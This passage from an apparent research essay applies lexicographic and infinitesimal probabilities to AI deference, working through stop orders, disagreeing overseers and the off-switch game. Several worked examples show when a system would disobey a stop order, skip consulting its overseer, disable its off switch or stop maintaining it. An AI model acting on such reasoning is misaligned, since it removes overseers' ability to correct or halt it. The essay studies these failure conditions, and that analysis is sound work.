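*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* describes the levels as a series of hypotheses, which fits the rule for updating. The chooser moves to the next hypothesis after observing something that the current one gave probability zero. The second level is then what the chooser would believe after learning that every state in the first was false. On this reading, the second-level probabilities in the signature example are the system's actual estimate of how an order goes wrong when it does. A designer could take them from records of past errors, even though the first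 level is a policy and not an estimate.

The axiom has been criticised because its second condition comes close to assuming the result. *Lexicographic probabilities and robustness* (Petri, 2020) replaces it with a condition on how preferences respond to small changes in payoffs. If the chooser prefers x to y, then x and y must differ in some state where small enough changes to their payoffs do not change the preference. Petri proves that an LPS satisfies this condition if and only if it is an LCPS.

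The coin example shows why overlapping levels fail the test. The bet that pays 2 on heads and the bet that pays 1 on heads or tails differ only in those two states. The first bet loses at the first level if it pays a cent less on heads, or if the other pays a cent more on tails. In every state, some small change reverses the preference.

With separate levels, such a state always exists. The two acts must differ in some state at the level that decides between them. No earlier level gives that state any weight, so a change there doesn't break the earlier ties, and a small enough change won't reverse the ranking at the deciding level either.

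Robustness is a mild requirement, since one safe state is enough to meet it. The preference for saving work over discarding it meets this requirement, because small changes to what happens after a mistaken order don't affect that preference. Meeting the requirement does not prevent the sudden switch to discarding when saving is very slightly worse at the first level.

### Errors that the system cannot rank

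With an LPS, the designer must either rank the possible errors or give them definite probabilities at a shared level. Often nobody knows enough to do either. Siniscalchi (2020), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, gives a theory of agents who take every surprise into account without committing to a full ranking.

The theory starts from what the chooser would believe after each thing it might observe. Many LPSs may fit those beliefs. The chooser strictly prefers one act to another only if the first ranks strictly higher under every LPS that fits.

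In Siniscalchi's example, Apple is certain that no rival will succeed in making a foldable phone. If Samsung did make one, Apple would be certain that Samsung could not go on to make a tablet.

| Policy | No rival succeeds | Samsung makes only a phone | Samsung makes a phone and a tablet | Huawei makes a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Invest only if Samsung makes a phone | 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 + x |
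| Invest now | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Investing now is worse than both other policies because Apple's main belief is that no rival will succeed. If x is zero, Apple prefers doing nothing to waiting for Samsung. These two policies differ only if Samsung makes a phone. Apple would then still expect no tablet, so it would expect −2 from doing nothing and −3 from waiting. Because Apple doesn't expect a phone, and wouldn't expect a tablet even after seeing a phone, every LPS that fits its beliefs ranks a phone and a tablet together below a phone alone.

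If x is positive, waiting is also better than doing nothing when Huawei succeeds. Apple's beliefs don't determine whether Huawei's success would be more or less surprising than Samsung's. Some of the LPSs now favour waiting and others favour doing nothing, so Apple has no preference between the two options.

Suppose, similarly, that a system cannot rank mistakes against forgeries. Every fitting LPS has the right order at its first level, so both ways of stopping are strictly better than carrying on. Saving and discarding are unranked, because saving is better if mistakes come first and discarding is better if forgeries do. The system therefore defers without the designer having to invent a ranking, but it still needs another rule for choosing how to stop.

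Siniscalchi derives these preferences from axioms that keep transitivity but don't require the chooser to be able to compare every pair of acts. The first eight axioms also allow other preferences with the same utilities and beliefs, but these include every strict ranking in Siniscalchi's theory and may add more. Any system that satisfies the eight axioms and holds the beliefs just described would therefore prefer either way of stopping to carrying on.

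Comparing acts two at a time can still give odd results. Suppose the system could also save an encrypted copy of its work. This would be worth 10 if the order is right and 2.5 if it is mistaken or forged, since an encrypted copy is slow to restore but of little use to a forger. The encrypted copy beats discarding if mistakes come first, and it beats saving if forgeries come first, so it is unranked against both and the system may choose it. Now suppose the system could also toss a coin between saving and discarding. This is worth 10 if the order is right and 3 otherwise, so it weakly dominates the encrypted copy. Adding the coin toss therefore makes the encrypted copy unacceptable, even though the coin toss only mixes two options the system already had.

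*Lexicographic Choice Functions* (Van Camp, De Cooman and Miranda, 2017) studies this problem using rules that take a finite menu and return every option the chooser would not reject. Under its convexity axiom, adding mixtures of existing options to a menu never causes the chooser to reject an option it had accepted. Van Camp and colleagues prove that, for rules that depend only on pairwise comparisons and meet their other conditions, convexity holds exactly when the comparisons come from a single LPS. A system that meets those other conditions but can't rank its errors must therefore either violate convexity or use more than pairwise comparisons.

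The chooser can also use several LPSs and keep every option that is best under at least one of them. This rule satisfies convexity and still allows options to be incomparable. In the example, it allows both saving, which is best if mistakes come first, and discarding, which is best if forgeries do. It rejects carrying on and the encrypted copy, which is never best.

The result depends on which LPSs the designer includes. If the encrypted copy were worth 3.5 after either error, it would be a sensible hedge, but an LPS that puts mistakes first would still choose saving, and one that puts forgeries first would still choose discarding. The copy is best only for an LPS that puts the two errors at the same level with suitable probabilities, such as a quarter for a mistake and three quarters for a forgery, which make saving and discarding worth only 3 each. If the designer includes only LPSs that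 rank one error strictly above the other, the system will never hedge between them.

Van Camp and colleagues also show that the most cautious convex rule compatible with a given set of pairwise preferences is of this kind. It keeps every option that is optimal under at least one LPS consistent with those preferences.

### Two overseers who disagree

A second overseer might catch the first one's mistakes, but the system then has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose overseer A orders the system to stop and overseer B orders it to carry on. Exactly one of them is wrong. The system's main theory, its first level, is that neither overseer ever errs, so the disagreement forces the system to drop that theory.

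Hammond shows that knowing each overseer is right with probability one, and that their errors are independent, does not determine the combined beliefs about them. The case in which neither errs comes first, and the case in which both err comes last. In between, the case in which only A errs could come before the case in which only B errs, after it, or at the same level, with any odds between the two. All of these possibilities satisfy a reasonable definition of independence, on which learning about one overseer leaves beliefs about the other unchanged.

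Infinitesimal probabilities settle the matter, because one can multiply them. Let a and b be the error rates of A and B, and suppose that before hearing from them the system thought a stop and a continuation equally likely to be right. After the disagreement, the odds that A is wrong rather than B are

a(1 − b) to b(1 − a).

If A and B have the same infinitesimal error rate ε, they are equally likely to be wrong. If A's error rate is ε² and B's is ε, the probability that A is wrong is ε / (1 + 2ε), which is infinitesimal, so the system sides with A.

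| A's error rate (A orders a stop) | B's error rate (B says carry on) | Probability that A is wrong | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 1/2 | Carries on |
| ε | 3ε | About 1/4 | Carries on |
| ε | ε² | Nearly 1 | Carries on |
| ε² | ε | Infinitesimal | Stops and saves the work |

With even odds, stopping and saving is worth 8 on average, while the chance of a million makes carrying on worth 500,000, so the system carries on. It would have obeyed A, whatever the stakes, if she were the only overseer, but it ignores her when an equally reliable colleague disagrees. It would also ignore an overseer three times as reliable as her colleague, and only an infinitely more reliable one could still stop it.

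The system would also disobey the stop order at ordinary error rates. If A errs once in 10,000 decisions and B once in 100, the probability that A is the one in error is about 1%, which is a thousand times the threshold for disobeying.

A designer who wants either overseer to be able to stop the system could assign different rates to the two kinds of error. Suppose each overseer wrongly orders a stop with probability ε² and wrongly says "carry on" with probability ε. When the overseers disagree, a mistaken "carry on" is then infinitely more likely than a mistaken stop, so the system stops. This again expresses a policy as a belief, because real overseers do not make one kind of error infinitely less often than the other.

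When two equally reliable overseers disagree, a third can break the tie. If all three have error rate ε, a lone dissenter is wrong with probability about ε, while the other two are both wrong with probability about ε², so the system sides with the majority. But if the dissenter's error rate is ε², both sides are again equally likely to be wrong.

### What independence means when errors are infinitesimal

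Those calculations multiply error rates, which is legitimate only if the errors are independent. Blume and colleagues compare three definitions of independence:

- The probability of each combination is exactly the product of the separate probabilities.
- Learning about one overseer never changes the chooser's preferences between acts whose outcomes depend only on the other.
- The probability of each combination differs from the product by no more than an infinitesimal.

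For ordinary probabilities, the three are equivalent. With infinitesimals, each is weaker than the one before it.

The game theorist Roger Myerson supplied the example that distinguishes the product definition from the preference-based one. The table below has the properties described. Each overseer's order may be sound, result from a misreading, or come from an impostor.

| | B sound | B misread | B an impostor |
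|---|---|---|---|
| **A sound** | 1 − 2ε − 4ε² − 2ε³ − ε⁴ | ε | 2ε² |
| **A misread** | ε | ε² | ε³ |
| **A an impostor** | ε² | ε³ | ε⁴ |

In every row, a sound order from B is infinitely more likely than a misreading, and a misreading is infinitely more likely than an impostor. Learning about A therefore never changes a choice that depends only on B. The same pattern holds in the columns, so the errors are independent under the preference definition of independence.

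The failures affecting A's and B's orders are not independent by the product definition. When the other overseer's order is sound, an impostor posing as B is twice as likely as one posing as A, while misreadings are equally likely for both. If the joint probabilities were products, an impostor for B with a misreading for A would therefore be twice as likely as the reverse, but the table gives both cases ε³. No other set of products would lead to the same choices, because choices reveal the ratio between two probabilities of the same order in ε.

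The third definition is too weak to be of much use here. Suppose overseers A and B rely on the same report, so that when one is wrong, the other nearly always is too. They might both be wrong with infinitesimal probability ε, and each be wrong alone with probability ε². The probability that both are wrong and the product of their individual probabilities of being wrong are then both infinitesimal, so they differ by no more than an infinitesimal. Under this definition, the errors are independent, although learning that A is wrong makes it almost certain that B is.

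The difference matters when there is a third overseer. Suppose A and B say "carry on" and C, whose error rate is ε, orders a stop. A system that treats the errors as independent will side with the majority. But if A and B rely on the same report and err only when it is faulty, they are both wrong with probability ε, and it is equally likely that they are right or that C is.

A system's choices may not reveal its beliefs. In an example of Halpern's, two events each have probability ε, and the probability that both occur is ε² in one version and ε³ in the other. The events are independent only in the first version, yet both versions lead to the same choices because the joint event ranks last in each. If the events are errors by overseers A and B, no test involving only those two could tell the versions apart. The difference would appear only if a third overseer with error rate ε² contradicted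 them both. The system would then consider the two sides equally likely to be right in the first version, but would side with A and B in the second.

Hammond concludes that lists of levels are too coarse for problems with several independent sources of chance, and proposes replacing them with a number system built from the real numbers and a single infinitesimal ε. Each probability is a ratio of polynomials in ε, so multiplication gives the combined probabilities directly. A ranking would be enough for a single overseer, but with several the designer has to state how small each one's error rate is compared with every other, as a power of ε and a coefficient.

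## Trusting the overseer's competence without ruling anything out

So far, an overseer's errors have been states, meaning facts that the system can't influence and nobody chooses. But an overseer chooses whether to check an order before sending it, and a system may have views about how she chooses. Suppose checking is better for her whatever the system does. The system has received a stop order and can't tell whether she checked it. It can stop with or without keeping a copy of its work.

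| | She checked the order | She didn't check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and keep a copy | 10 | 6 |
| Stop without a copy | 10 | 0 |

Keeping a copy weakly dominates not keeping one, so a cautious system keeps it. It has a reason to do so only if it gives some probability to the overseer not having checked her order. But if it believes that she is rational, it should be certain that she checked, and then it has no reason to keep the copy. In 1992 the economist Larry Samuelson drew attention to this conflict between caution, which requires a player to consider every move the other might make, and belief in the other's rationality, which requires the player to exclude some.

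Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, resolve the conflict with a lexicographic probability system. At the first level, the AI system is certain that she checked the order, and at the second it supposes that she didn't. It therefore keeps the copy while holding an unchecked order infinitely less likely than a checked one. Brandenburger and colleagues call this attitude assuming the event that she checked. Assuming an event is weaker than believing it, which means treating its complement as Savage-null, because the AI system still considers what happens if she didn't check.

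### Assuming an event

Take a system whose levels p₁, …, p_K cover separate sets of states and between them leave no state out. It assumes an event E when, for some level j,

- p_k(E) = 1 at every level k up to and including j,
- p_k(E) = 0 at every level after j, and
- every part of E has a positive probability at some level.

In other words, the levels up to j lie inside E and cover all of it, and the later levels lie outside it. With finitely many states, the third condition holds automatically because each state has positive probability at some level, but with infinitely many it is a real restriction.

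Brandenburger and colleagues show that this definition matches a condition on preferences. With finitely many states, a system assumes E when every strict preference it has conditional on E is also one it has unconditionally, which amounts to considering E infinitely more likely than its complement.

The earlier stop order could be right, mistaken or forged, and one version of the system put these states on levels one, two and three, in that order. The table gives the probability of three events at each level.

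| Event | First level | Second level | Third level | Does the system assume it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order is right | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The order is genuine (right or mistaken) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The overseer made no mistake (right or forged) | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The last row is odd because the system assumes that the order is right but not that the overseer made no mistake, even though the first claim implies the second. Anyone certain of the first must be certain of the second. The two ways of stopping tie if the order is right, but saving the work is better after a mistake and discarding it is better after a forgery. Given that the overseer made no mistake, the system would discard the work. Without that information, it considers mistakes before forgeries and saves the work. Because these preferences differ, the system doesn't assume that the overseer made no mistake.

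A system can therefore assume an event without assuming every larger event that contains it. Brandenburger and colleagues explain that a larger event may include a state that the chooser considers only at a later level. Once she considers that state, she should also consider every other state at that level or an earlier one, and some of those may lie outside the larger event and still matter to her choice.

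A designer who says that the system "assumes the overseer is competent" therefore still needs to say what competence means. The system in the table assumes that her orders are right, but not that she makes no mistakes of her own, since a forged order isn't her mistake. Ranking forgery ahead of mistakes would fix this, but then the system would discard the work and would no longer assume that the order is genuine. No ranking lets the system assume both that she makes no mistakes and that the order is genuine, because with finitely many states, one of any two assumed events must contain the other, and neither of these does. If mistakes and forgeries share a level, the system assumes neither.

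This part of the theory applies to machines with little adjustment. It concerns only the system's own preferences, so it doesn't matter how the overseer reasons or whether she knows about levels.

### When the levels overlap

Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, see no good reason to insist that the levels cover separate states. They find nothing strange in a bettor like the earlier one, who first treats a coin as fair and then supposes that it favours heads. Levels can also be separate in a full description of a situation but overlap in a partial one. A system might first suppose that the overseer orders a stop because a machine is overheating, and then that she orders it because she misread a gauge. These are different states, but a description that includes only her order does not distinguish them.

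The second condition can give the wrong result when levels overlap. As before, when the first level is certain that the order is right, a second level split evenly between a right order and a mistake leads to the same choices as one that is certain of a mistake. The system should therefore assume that the order is right in both cases, but the condition requires the second level to give a right order a probability of zero, and the split level gives it one half.

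Dekel and colleagues replace the condition with a weaker one. Within E, each level after j must be a weighted sum of the levels up to j, where the weights may be negative. These later levels then don't affect comparisons between acts that differ only within E. In the example, the second level's probability for a right order is half the first level's, so the system meets the weaker condition.

Some overlaps are more harmful. Suppose again that the order may be right because of overheating or a break-in, and that the system has the following beliefs.

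| | Overheating | Break-in | Mistaken order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second level | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third level | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Stopping method A is worth 1 after a break-in and 0 otherwise. Method B is worth 1 after overheating or a mistake, and 0 after a break-in. They tie at the first level and B is better at the second, so the system prefers B. If it knew that the order was right, it would skip the second level and choose A at the third. The outcomes after a mistake therefore reverse its preference, so it doesn't assume that the order is right.

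It does pass a weaker test, which Geir Asheim and Martin Dufwenberg proposed in 2003. If one act weakly dominates another across the states in E, the system must strictly prefer it. The two tests agree when there are finitely many states and the levels don't overlap and together cover every state. Dekel and colleagues show that the tests differ when levels overlap. For a stop order, the weaker test may be enough. If stopping is better than carrying on for every reason the order might be right, a system that passes the test will stop, even if the possibility that the order is a mistake affects how it stops.

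### What the overseer expects of the system

A system may have to prepare for a task before it knows whether the overseer will hand it over, so each side must predict the other. In *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, Catonini and De Vito (2023) use a game whose payoffs fit this situation. Suppose the overseer can keep the task or hand it over for one of two plans, and the system prepares one of those plans. The first number in each cell is the overseer's payoff and the second is the system's.

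| | System prepares plan A | System prepares plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer keeps the task | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Overseer hands it over for plan A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Overseer hands it over for plan B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

One way to solve the game is iterated admissibility, which removes every weakly dominated act, then every act that is weakly dominated in the smaller game, and so on. Handing over the task for plan B gets the overseer at most 1, while keeping the task gets her 2, so that act is removed first. For the system, preparing plan A then weakly dominates preparing plan B. Once the system is sure to prepare plan A, the overseer does better by handing over the task for it than by keeping the task. After three rounds, the only acts left are the system preparing plan A and the overseer handing over the task for it.

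To find out which beliefs justify this reasoning, Brandenburger and colleagues give each player a type, which is a list of levels over what the other player will do and which type the other player is. The other player's type includes beliefs about the first player, so types describe beliefs about beliefs to any depth. A player is rational if its levels leave nothing out and it chooses a best act by them, so a player who calculates perfectly but has ruled out a possibility counts as irrational.

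They then consider an infinite list of conditions. The system is rational and assumes that the overseer is rational. It also assumes that she, in turn, assumes that the system is rational, and so on. The same conditions apply to the overseer, with the roles reversed. They call the whole list rationality and common assumption of rationality.

The list of conditions doesn't guarantee the outcome of iterated admissibility. Suppose that in the system's first level of belief the overseer keeps the task, in its second she hands it over for plan B, and in its third she hands it over for plan A. The system then prepares plan B. If she expects this, she keeps the task and both get 2. When these are the only types in the model, all the conditions hold. Keeping the task is her only rational act, so the system can assume that she is rational while ranking her two irrational acts in either order.

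Acts consistent with the whole list always form what Brandenburger and colleagues call a self-admissible set. Each act in the set is admissible both in the full game and when the other player keeps to the set. If an act in the set is equivalent to a mixture of other acts, the set also contains those acts. Every self-admissible set results from some choice of possible types.

The result changes if the model is complete, meaning that it includes every type whose levels leave nothing out and at least one type that has ruled something out. A complete model contains an overseer who expects plan A and so rationally hands over the task for it, but none who would rationally hand it over for plan B. A system that assumes she is rational must then consider a handover for plan A infinitely more likely than one for plan B, so it prepares plan A. In any complete model, the acts consistent with m steps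 of the list are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of removal.

Building a real system on this inference would be unsafe, because an actual overseer may not be rational in such a demanding sense. If she hurriedly hands over the task for plan B when the system has prepared plan A, both get nothing.

### Running out of levels

Brandenburger and colleagues prove that the whole list, with m going to infinity, cannot be satisfied by any pair of types in a complete and continuous model if at least one player's own choice ever affects that player's payoff. Continuous means roughly that similar types have similar beliefs.

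Let R₁ be the event that the overseer is rational, R₂ the event that she is rational and assumes the system is, and so on without end. Each event lies inside the one before. In a continuous complete model, each is also substantially smaller, so the system can't assume two of them at the same level. To assume R₂ as well as R₁, it needs an earlier level that lies wholly inside R₂, and for R₃ it needs one earlier still. A system with ten levels can therefore assume at most ten of these events. No system can assume all of them, because every list of levels has a first level.

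*Common Assumption of Rationality*, by Keisler and Lee (2023), traces the obstacle to the third condition for assuming an event, which requires every part of the event to have positive probability. What counts as a part depends on the model's open sets, which define which points are near one another. Suppose a system's first level spreads probability evenly over delays from zero to one second, and its second level gives probability one to the message never arriving. If the parts of an event are intervals of time, the system assumes that the message will arrive within a second. If a delay of exactly zero also counts as a part, the system doesn't assume this, because that delay has probability zero at both levels.

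The system has the same beliefs in both cases but needs a different amount of caution before it may assume something. Keisler and Lee call this amount the degree of caution. They prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many acts, one can choose the parts so that some types in a complete model satisfy the whole list. The acts consistent with the list are then exactly those that survive iterated admissibility. The events R₁, R₂ and so on still shrink without end, but from some point on, each contains something from every part of the one before, so the system can assume all the remaining events at a single level.

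They also prove that adding enough parts makes any model continuous without changing what any type believes at any depth. So two complete models can contain exactly the same beliefs, yet the whole list can be satisfiable in only one of them. This makes it hard to defend an early reading of the 2008 theorem, which attributed the impossibility to the variety of beliefs in a complete model.

A drawback of the new theorem is that the model Keisler and Lee construct depends on the game. They leave open whether one model could serve every game with the same acts. A program that stores a finite number of types avoids the impossibility and doesn't need this construction. It could satisfy every step of the list, as in the example where the overseer keeps the task, or only the first few. The hand-over game needs only two steps to justify its three rounds of removal, while the general proof in the 2008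 paper uses three levels for three rounds.

### Less demanding kinds of trust

Other researchers kept continuous models and relaxed the conditions for trusting the other player. Emiliano Catonini in 2013 and Chih-Chun Yang in 2015 proposed weak assumption, which keeps the first two conditions but divides an event into parts only by what the other player might do. A game with finitely many acts has finitely many such parts. The endless list then becomes possible in a continuous complete model and again leads to iterated admissibility.

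Catonini and De Vito also drop the second condition. Under their notion, cautious belief, the levels up to j must be certain of E and must together give positive probability to every act of the other player that is compatible with E. Later levels may then give weight to E again, in any proportions. One of their examples shows what this allows, and its payoffs can be illustrated with an overseer who chooses where to send an instruction from. She can use an old console, which is worse for her whatever the system does, or either of two new ones, which she likes equally. The system's payoffs depend on what it watches.

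| | Old console | First new console | Second new console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the old and first new consoles | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Watch the second new console | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Watch all three loosely | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A system that trusts the overseer to be rational begins by considering only the new consoles. If it thinks they are equally likely, every act is worth 2. If its next level gives equal probability to the old console and the second new one, watching all three is worth 2.5 at that level and every other act is worth 2, so the system watches all three.

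A rational overseer might well use the second new console. But if the system assumes that she is rational, its later levels must give rational overseers probability zero, so the overseer it imagines at that console must be one who has ruled something out. The same is true under weak assumption. Under cautious belief, the later level can describe a perfectly rational overseer.

Catonini and De Vito can therefore let both players be certain that both are cautious, be certain of each other's certainty, and so on, and still recover iterated admissibility. For some games, the approaches based on assumption can't do this. The theory is tidier, but a designer may not want that certainty, since real overseers do rule things out. Cautious belief also has drawbacks. The system may prefer one act to another given E, but what happens outside E can reverse that preference, as in the example with overheating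 and a break-in. Completeness is also no longer the right test of whether a model is rich enough. Catonini and De Vito construct a continuous complete model in which their version of the endless list is impossible, so they instead require the model to contain every pattern of beliefs that any finite model can produce.

Strong belief, which Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi introduced in 2002, suits a system that observes events as they happen. A player strongly believes an event if it gives the event probability one after every observation consistent with it. The system that kept trusting its orders when 1% of genuine signatures failed strongly believed that the order was right. In the hand-over game, suppose the system sees that it has the task but not which plan the overseer intends. If it strongly believes that she is rational, it infers that she intends plan A, because handing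 over the task for plan B would never have been rational.

| | What the system must cover before it considers that E is false | Whether later levels may return to E | Where the endless list is possible in a rich model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Every part of E | Only if this adds nothing to comparisons within E | In some discontinuous complete models |
| Weak assumption | Every act compatible with E | Only if this adds nothing to comparisons within E | In a continuous complete model |
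| Cautious belief | Every act compatible with E | Yes | In models that contain all finite patterns of belief |
| Strong belief | Every observation consistent with E | Not applicable, since it uses conditional probabilities | In the standard model of all conditional beliefs |

### Agreeing at the first level only

An overseer and a system may trust each other and still wonder whether they see the situation the same way. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities can't knowingly disagree. Even if each has private information, their resulting probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

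Bach and Cabessa (2023), in *Lexicographic agreeing to disagree and perfect equilibrium*, start both parties with the same list of levels. They prove that common knowledge then forces agreement at the first level, but not at deeper ones. In their example, merchants waiting for a ship may have to agree about its arrival in the usual kinds of weather but can still disagree about what to expect in a pirate attack.

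In a small example of how this can happen, the system can see whether a warning light is on, but the overseer can't. Both start with these levels.

| | Light off, plan safe | Light off, plan unsafe | Light on, plan safe | Light on, plan unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second level | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Third level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overseer learns nothing, so her probabilities that the plan is safe are 1, 1/2 and 0 at the three levels. The system's probabilities are 1 and then 0 in either case, because the third level drops out if the light is off and the first drops out if it is on. Each party can therefore work out the other's probabilities. They agree at the first level and disagree at the second.

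Bach and Cabessa restore full agreement by adding a condition called mutual absolute continuity, which requires each level to take into account either all of the parties' private information or none of it. The first level in the example breaks this condition because it allows for the light being off but not on.

They suggest that disagreement at deeper levels could lead the parties to act differently, but in the example it doesn't, at least when the outcomes depend only on whether the plan is safe. Both parties compare such acts first by their outcomes if the plan is safe and then, if those tie, by their outcomes if it isn't. The parties also agree more generally under Blume and colleagues' updating rule. If the system would prefer one such act to another whatever it saw, then anyone with the same starting levels and none of its information must prefer that act too. The same argument applies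 to the overseer's private information, so two parties whose lists are common knowledge rank these acts alike. The difference would matter if someone treated the second number as a forecast. The overseer would put the probability that the plan is safe if her main theory is false at one half, while a system that saw the light off would put it at zero.

The agreement theorem is much harder to apply to a person and a machine than the definition of assumption is. The person and the machine usually can't inspect each other's levels, and they rarely start with the same ones. For stop orders, a designer may even make their levels differ on purpose, by giving the system a first level that the overseer wouldn't share because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes.

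## Deciding whether to defer with beliefs arranged in levels

A brief search found no work that gives an AI system a lexicographic probability system about its overseer. The nearest research puts goals, rather than beliefs, in a strict order. Benavoli and colleagues rank compliance with a shutdown instruction above the task, and Nayebi (2025) ranks five separate utility functions, including one for deference. The rules below are therefore derived by applying the theorems of Blume and colleagues to the stop order and the off-switch game, and they still need testing on a real system.

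### The rule

For each level k, let Δₖ be the expected utility of deferring at that level minus the expected utility of some alternative, such as carrying on.

- If Δ₁ is positive, the system prefers deferring, whatever the later levels contain.
- If Δ₁ is zero, Δ₂ decides in the same way, then Δ₃, and so on.
- If Δ₁ is negative, the system prefers the alternative, whatever the later levels contain.

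The system defers if deferring is better than every alternative. A system whose first level of beliefs trusts the overseer therefore obeys the stop order, however valuable continuing might be if the overseer had given it by mistake.

The rule is just as rigid when the first level favours acting without asking. Suppose the system is certain at the first level that its plan is good, and consulting the overseer would take a minute. Deferring is then slightly worse at the first level, so the system goes ahead, even if its second level includes a state in which the plan poisons a water supply. Because later levels can't override a preference at the first, the designer has to make sure that the first level favours deferring.

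### An overseer who errs infinitely rarely

In the off-switch game, let d be the system's probability that its act is bad and e the probability that the overseer makes the wrong choice. A good act gains G and a bad one loses L. From the expected values that Wängberg and colleagues give, deferring is better than acting at once by

d(1 − e)L − (1 − d)eG.

With ordinary probabilities, this gives the threshold at which a system bypasses its overseer. If e is infinitesimal and d is ordinary, say 1%, the first term is an ordinary positive number and the second is infinitesimal for every real G. The system therefore defers however much it expects to gain by going ahead. It also prefers deferring to switching itself off, because the harm the overseer lets through is infinitesimal compared with the benefit.

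A system still defers when its doubt d is as small as one in a trillion, as long as asking has no downside. Bayes' theorem never turns an ordinary probability into an infinitesimal one if the evidence had an ordinary chance of appearing when the act was bad. A system that starts with ordinary doubt will therefore keep some, and will keep deferring. This bears on Yudkowsky's worry that a machine will stop deferring once it has learned all it can.

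But the system must have the doubt to begin with. If none of its first-level hypotheses includes the harm that a plan would do, d is zero at that level. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) similarly finds that systems that learn human values would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter in order to accept correction. A designer might try to meet this requirement by reserving some first-level probability for the possibility that a plan is bad for a reason the system can't represent, and by preventing evidence from lowering that probability.

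The overseer needs to be this reliable in only one respect. Wängberg and colleagues keep separate error rates for good and bad acts. If e₁ is the rate at which she blocks good acts and e₂ the rate at which she allows bad ones, deferring beats acting at once by

d(1 − e₂)L − (1 − d)e₁G.

Only e₁ has to be infinitesimal. Even if the overseer lets half of all bad acts through, the first term is still an ordinary positive number, so the system won't bypass her. If she lets through too much harm, the system may switch itself off instead, which is usually the safer failure.

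Benavoli and colleagues make a comparable assumption in their model, where the overseer's random errors affect her judgement of tasks but not her preference about shutdown, which they consider simple enough for a fallible person to understand. They seem right that such a person can understand the shutdown instruction, but knowing when to give it is harder.

The system can still bypass the overseer if asking her reduces utility by some amount c. At the first level, it asks only when the harm she would prevent, dL, exceeds c. If d is one in a million and L is 990, dL is about 0.001, so the system would go ahead without asking if c were 0.01. It would still obey if she told it to stop without being asked, because obeying her would not incur c.

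Another source of information could matter for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is limited because the person at the switch is the only source of information about the objective. *The Veto Variable* adds that a system with another source may prefer to disable its switch, learn from that source, and then decide. If the overseer is perfect at the first level, no other source can lead to better choices there, but an equally accurate source that takes fewer resources to consult can still be preferable.

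### When both chances of error are infinitesimal

Suppose the system is certain at the first level that its act is good, so d is infinitesimal too. Deferring and acting at once now tie at the first level, since both bring G. The difference between them is

dL − eG + de(G − L).

The last term is infinitely smaller than at least one of the other two, so the sign of dL − eG determines whether the system defers, unless dL − eG is exactly zero. In that case, the system defers if the overseer is less likely to err than the system is. The table uses an infinitesimal ε to compare the two chances of error.

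| Chance that the act is bad (d) | Chance that the overseer errs (e) | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | ε | Defers at any stakes |
| ε | ε² | Defers at any stakes |
| ε | ε | Defers if L is greater than G |
| ε | 3ε | Defers if L is greater than 3G |
| ε² | ε | Acts at once at any stakes |
| ε | 1% | Acts at once at any stakes |

One level down, the decision again depends on the stakes and on whether the system trusts itself or the overseer more. If a good act gains 1,000,000 and a bad one loses 10, the system defers only if it considers its own error at least 100,000 times as likely as the overseer's. An ordinary maximiser that assigned very small probabilities to both errors would require practically the same ratio.

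To avoid this comparison, the designer has to make the overseer's error infinitely less likely than the system's own. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* mentions another option, which is to tell the system to defer whenever it is indifferent. This would skip the second level, but any disadvantage to asking would break the tie and let the system go ahead. If asking had no disadvantage, the system would ask about every act it was sure of. The same paper warns that a system which defers whenever it can affect the chance of shutdown undermines the reason for giving it autonomy.

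### What the system concludes from a stop order

When both chances of error are infinitesimal, the first level contains only one state, in which the act is good and the overseer allows it. A stop order therefore has probability zero at that level. If she gives one, either the act is bad and she has noticed, or the act is good and she has made a mistake. The system then drops its first level and compares these two explanations.

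With infinitesimals, as Blume and colleagues point out, the usual formula for conditional probability still works. It gives

Pr(act is bad | stop) = d(1 − e) / [d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e],

which is d/(d + e) apart from an infinitesimal. If the two chances are equal, the system now thinks it is as likely as not that its act is bad. If e is three times d, it gives this a probability of a quarter. With G at 10 and L at 50, carrying on is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −5, so it stops. With L at 20, carrying on is worth 2.5, and it disobeys. If e is infinitely smaller than d, it is practically certain that it was wrong, and if d is infinitely smaller than e, it dismisses the order as a slip.

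Such a system has little reason to maintain its off switch. The switch matters only if someone uses it, which is impossible under the system's first-level beliefs, so the system won't give up any real value to keep it working. A system that has ordinary doubt and believes at the first level that its overseer is perfect would give up as much as it gains by letting the overseer decide, up to the smaller of dL and (1 − d)G.

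Ordinary doubt causes a different problem when the overseer is wrong. Suppose d is 0.1%. If she errs 1% of the time, a stop order raises the probability that the act is bad to about 9%. If her chance of error is infinitesimal, the order raises that probability almost to one. A single mistaken order would then persuade the system that a good kind of act was harmful, and it might apply that belief in other tasks. The designer could have the system use an ordinary error rate when it learns and an infinitesimal one when it chooses, but the system would then defer because of a rule about orders rather than its actual beliefs.

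### When a mistaken order would be catastrophic

The most obvious objection is that a system with a trusting first level ignores the stakes even when they are real. Critch and Krueger's electrical grid is the standard example.

A defence of the rule must start with how often a system is right when it reports enormous stakes. Suppose 1% of stop orders are mistakes, and the system reports that carrying on after a mistaken order is worth 1,000,000. If such reports are always accurate, disobeying is worth 10,000 on average and obeying about 10. If only a fraction f are accurate and carrying on gains nothing otherwise, disobeying is worth 10,000f on average, so obeying is better when f is below about one in a thousand.

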